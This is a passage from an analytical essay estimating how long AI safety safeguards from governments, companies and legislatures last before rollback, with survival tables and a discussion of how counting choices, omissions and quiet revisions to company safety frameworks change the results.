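| Perfect record | Shortcut, 3/n | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case (the court order) | Meaningless | 95% |
| 2 cases (SB 53 and the Texas law since they applied) | Meaningless | 78% |
| 7 cases (executive safeguards at 339 days) | 43% | 35% |
| 30 cases | 10% | 9.5% |

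The survival of SB 53 and the Texas law for eleven months is thus compatible with a chance as high as 78% that such a law fails within that time. The true risk is probably far lower, but the support for that has to come from other evidence, such as the older studies of American agencies and laws. Bringing the upper limit below 10% would require 29 independent laws that all survived eleven months.

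### What distorts the count

All four executive rollbacks came after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that endings are independent, but these four are closer to one observation than to four. The same problem affects the legislative rollbacks to a lesser degree, since one decision in Colorado and one in the EU each produced two rollbacks.

The change of president also determined how long executive safeguards lasted. Order 14110 lasted 448 days because Biden signed it 448 days before he left office. If he had signed it on 1 February 2021 and Trump had still revoked it when he did, it would have lasted almost four years without being any better protected. The best measure of an executive safeguard's durability is probably the number of hostile successors who leave it in place, and the United States has had only one such successor since 2023.

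Some safeguards last because they require little. Two of the three company safeguards that have not been rolled back are loosely worded joint pledges that nobody is in charge of enforcing. Excluding those two, companies rolled back five of six safeguards. The two newest laws in the table, from Texas and California, are also among the mildest. Clark and colleagues point out that the Kaplan-Meier method assumes subjects have the same chance of survival whether they enter a study early or late. That assumption probably doesn't hold for these safeguards.

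A rollback also attracts more attention than a rule that nobody changes. The table omits the orders that the FTC finalised against DoNotPay and Workado in 2025 because little has been reported about them since. If both are still intact, adding them would lower the executive count from four of seven to four of nine. The table has the same gap for statutes. California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), but only two rows in the table come from there.

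The omissions don't all bias the count in the same direction, though. The count includes both government institutes only for testing models, which they continued. Adding their work on bias and fairness, which both dropped, would bring the executive total to six of nine.

Companies' quiet rollbacks are also easy to miss. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced every commitment in the safety frameworks of seven companies through twelve revisions. In their announcements, the companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from its definition of dangerously fast AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

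Zhu's data are a useful check on the table's eight company rows because they don't depend on which promises became famous. Across the twelve revisions, the companies weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of 536 commitments, or 43%. Anthropic did this to 47 of 73 commitments in its first major revision, after 392 days, and OpenAI did it to 30 of 41 in its first, after 484 days. The company rows may therefore make companies look more reliable than they were.

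However, the 43% can't be compared with the figures for laws, because nobody has gone through the EU AI Act clause by clause in the same way. Zhu counts small edits that a newspaper would ignore, and codes a change as weakening if it partly strengthens and partly weakens a commitment. Zhu also left out four of Anthropic's smaller revisions, and the one smaller revision checked in full changed only five of 61 commitments. Language models did the first coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu settled disagreements, so a second human reader might code some changes differently.

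Finally, a statute can stay intact while the protection under it shrinks. SB 53 counts as intact here, although companies can rewrite the frameworks it requires. Zhu found that 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them in revisions made before the law applied, compared with 72% in revisions made afterwards. With six revisions in each group, the difference is too small to show a clear improvement. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with the law went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can read its list of changes but can't check it against the old texts.

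### Recounting

Dating a rollback takes judgement. The table lists Anthropic's pause promise as lasting 889 days, but GovAI notes that the policy always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to cases where a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. On a stricter reading, the promise weakened then, after 392 days. Using that date raises the number of company rollbacks within 400 days from three of eight to four, but changes the 900-day estimate only slightly, from 31% to 33%.

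Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with precautions. But the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds, and the table excludes it. Including it would lower the company estimate to 27%.

The results differ more after changing when the clock starts or how postponements are treated. If the clock starts on the application date, Colorado's two duties and the EU's high-risk rules can either count as failures on day zero, since they protected nobody when they were due to, or be left out, since their clock never started. If postponements are ignored, the EU's high-risk rules count as surviving again. So do the White House memo's testing duty and Colorado's human review, which lawmakers weakened in one way and strengthened in another. Colorado's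 duty to prevent discrimination still fails, because lawmakers later removed it.

| Way of counting | Executives | Companies | Legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled back within 339 days of adoption | 0 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 9 |
| Rolled back within 400 days of adoption | 3 of 7 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 9 |
| Rolled back by 6 December 2026 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| The same, ignoring postponements | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 9 |
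| Estimated to last 900 days without a rollback | 38% | 31% | 21% |
| The same, ignoring postponements | 54% | 31% | 53% |
| Rolled back within 339 days of application, with duties that never began as failures | 2 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| The same, leaving those duties out | 2 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 6 |

No ranking of legislatures, executives and companies holds in all eight lines. Legislatures do better than companies in six, and the two exceptions are lines where a delay counts as a failure. Legislatures do better than executives in four lines and worse in four. Executives do better than companies in five, but in most of those one more rollback could erase the difference.

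The most important choice in this count is whether to include laws whose duties lawmakers postponed before they began. For someone who needed protection from a biased hiring program in August 2026, a European rule that starts in December 2027 is too late, and the postponement was a failure. But someone asking whether the EU will eventually regulate such programs can reasonably treat the rule as intact.

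Legislatures' record looks best if we count only duties that reached their application date. Of the six such duties in the table, a judge ended one after 15 days, and lawmakers have weakened only one, the EU's duty on staff knowledge, after almost a year and a half. This is a small sample, and two of the six have applied for only eleven months.
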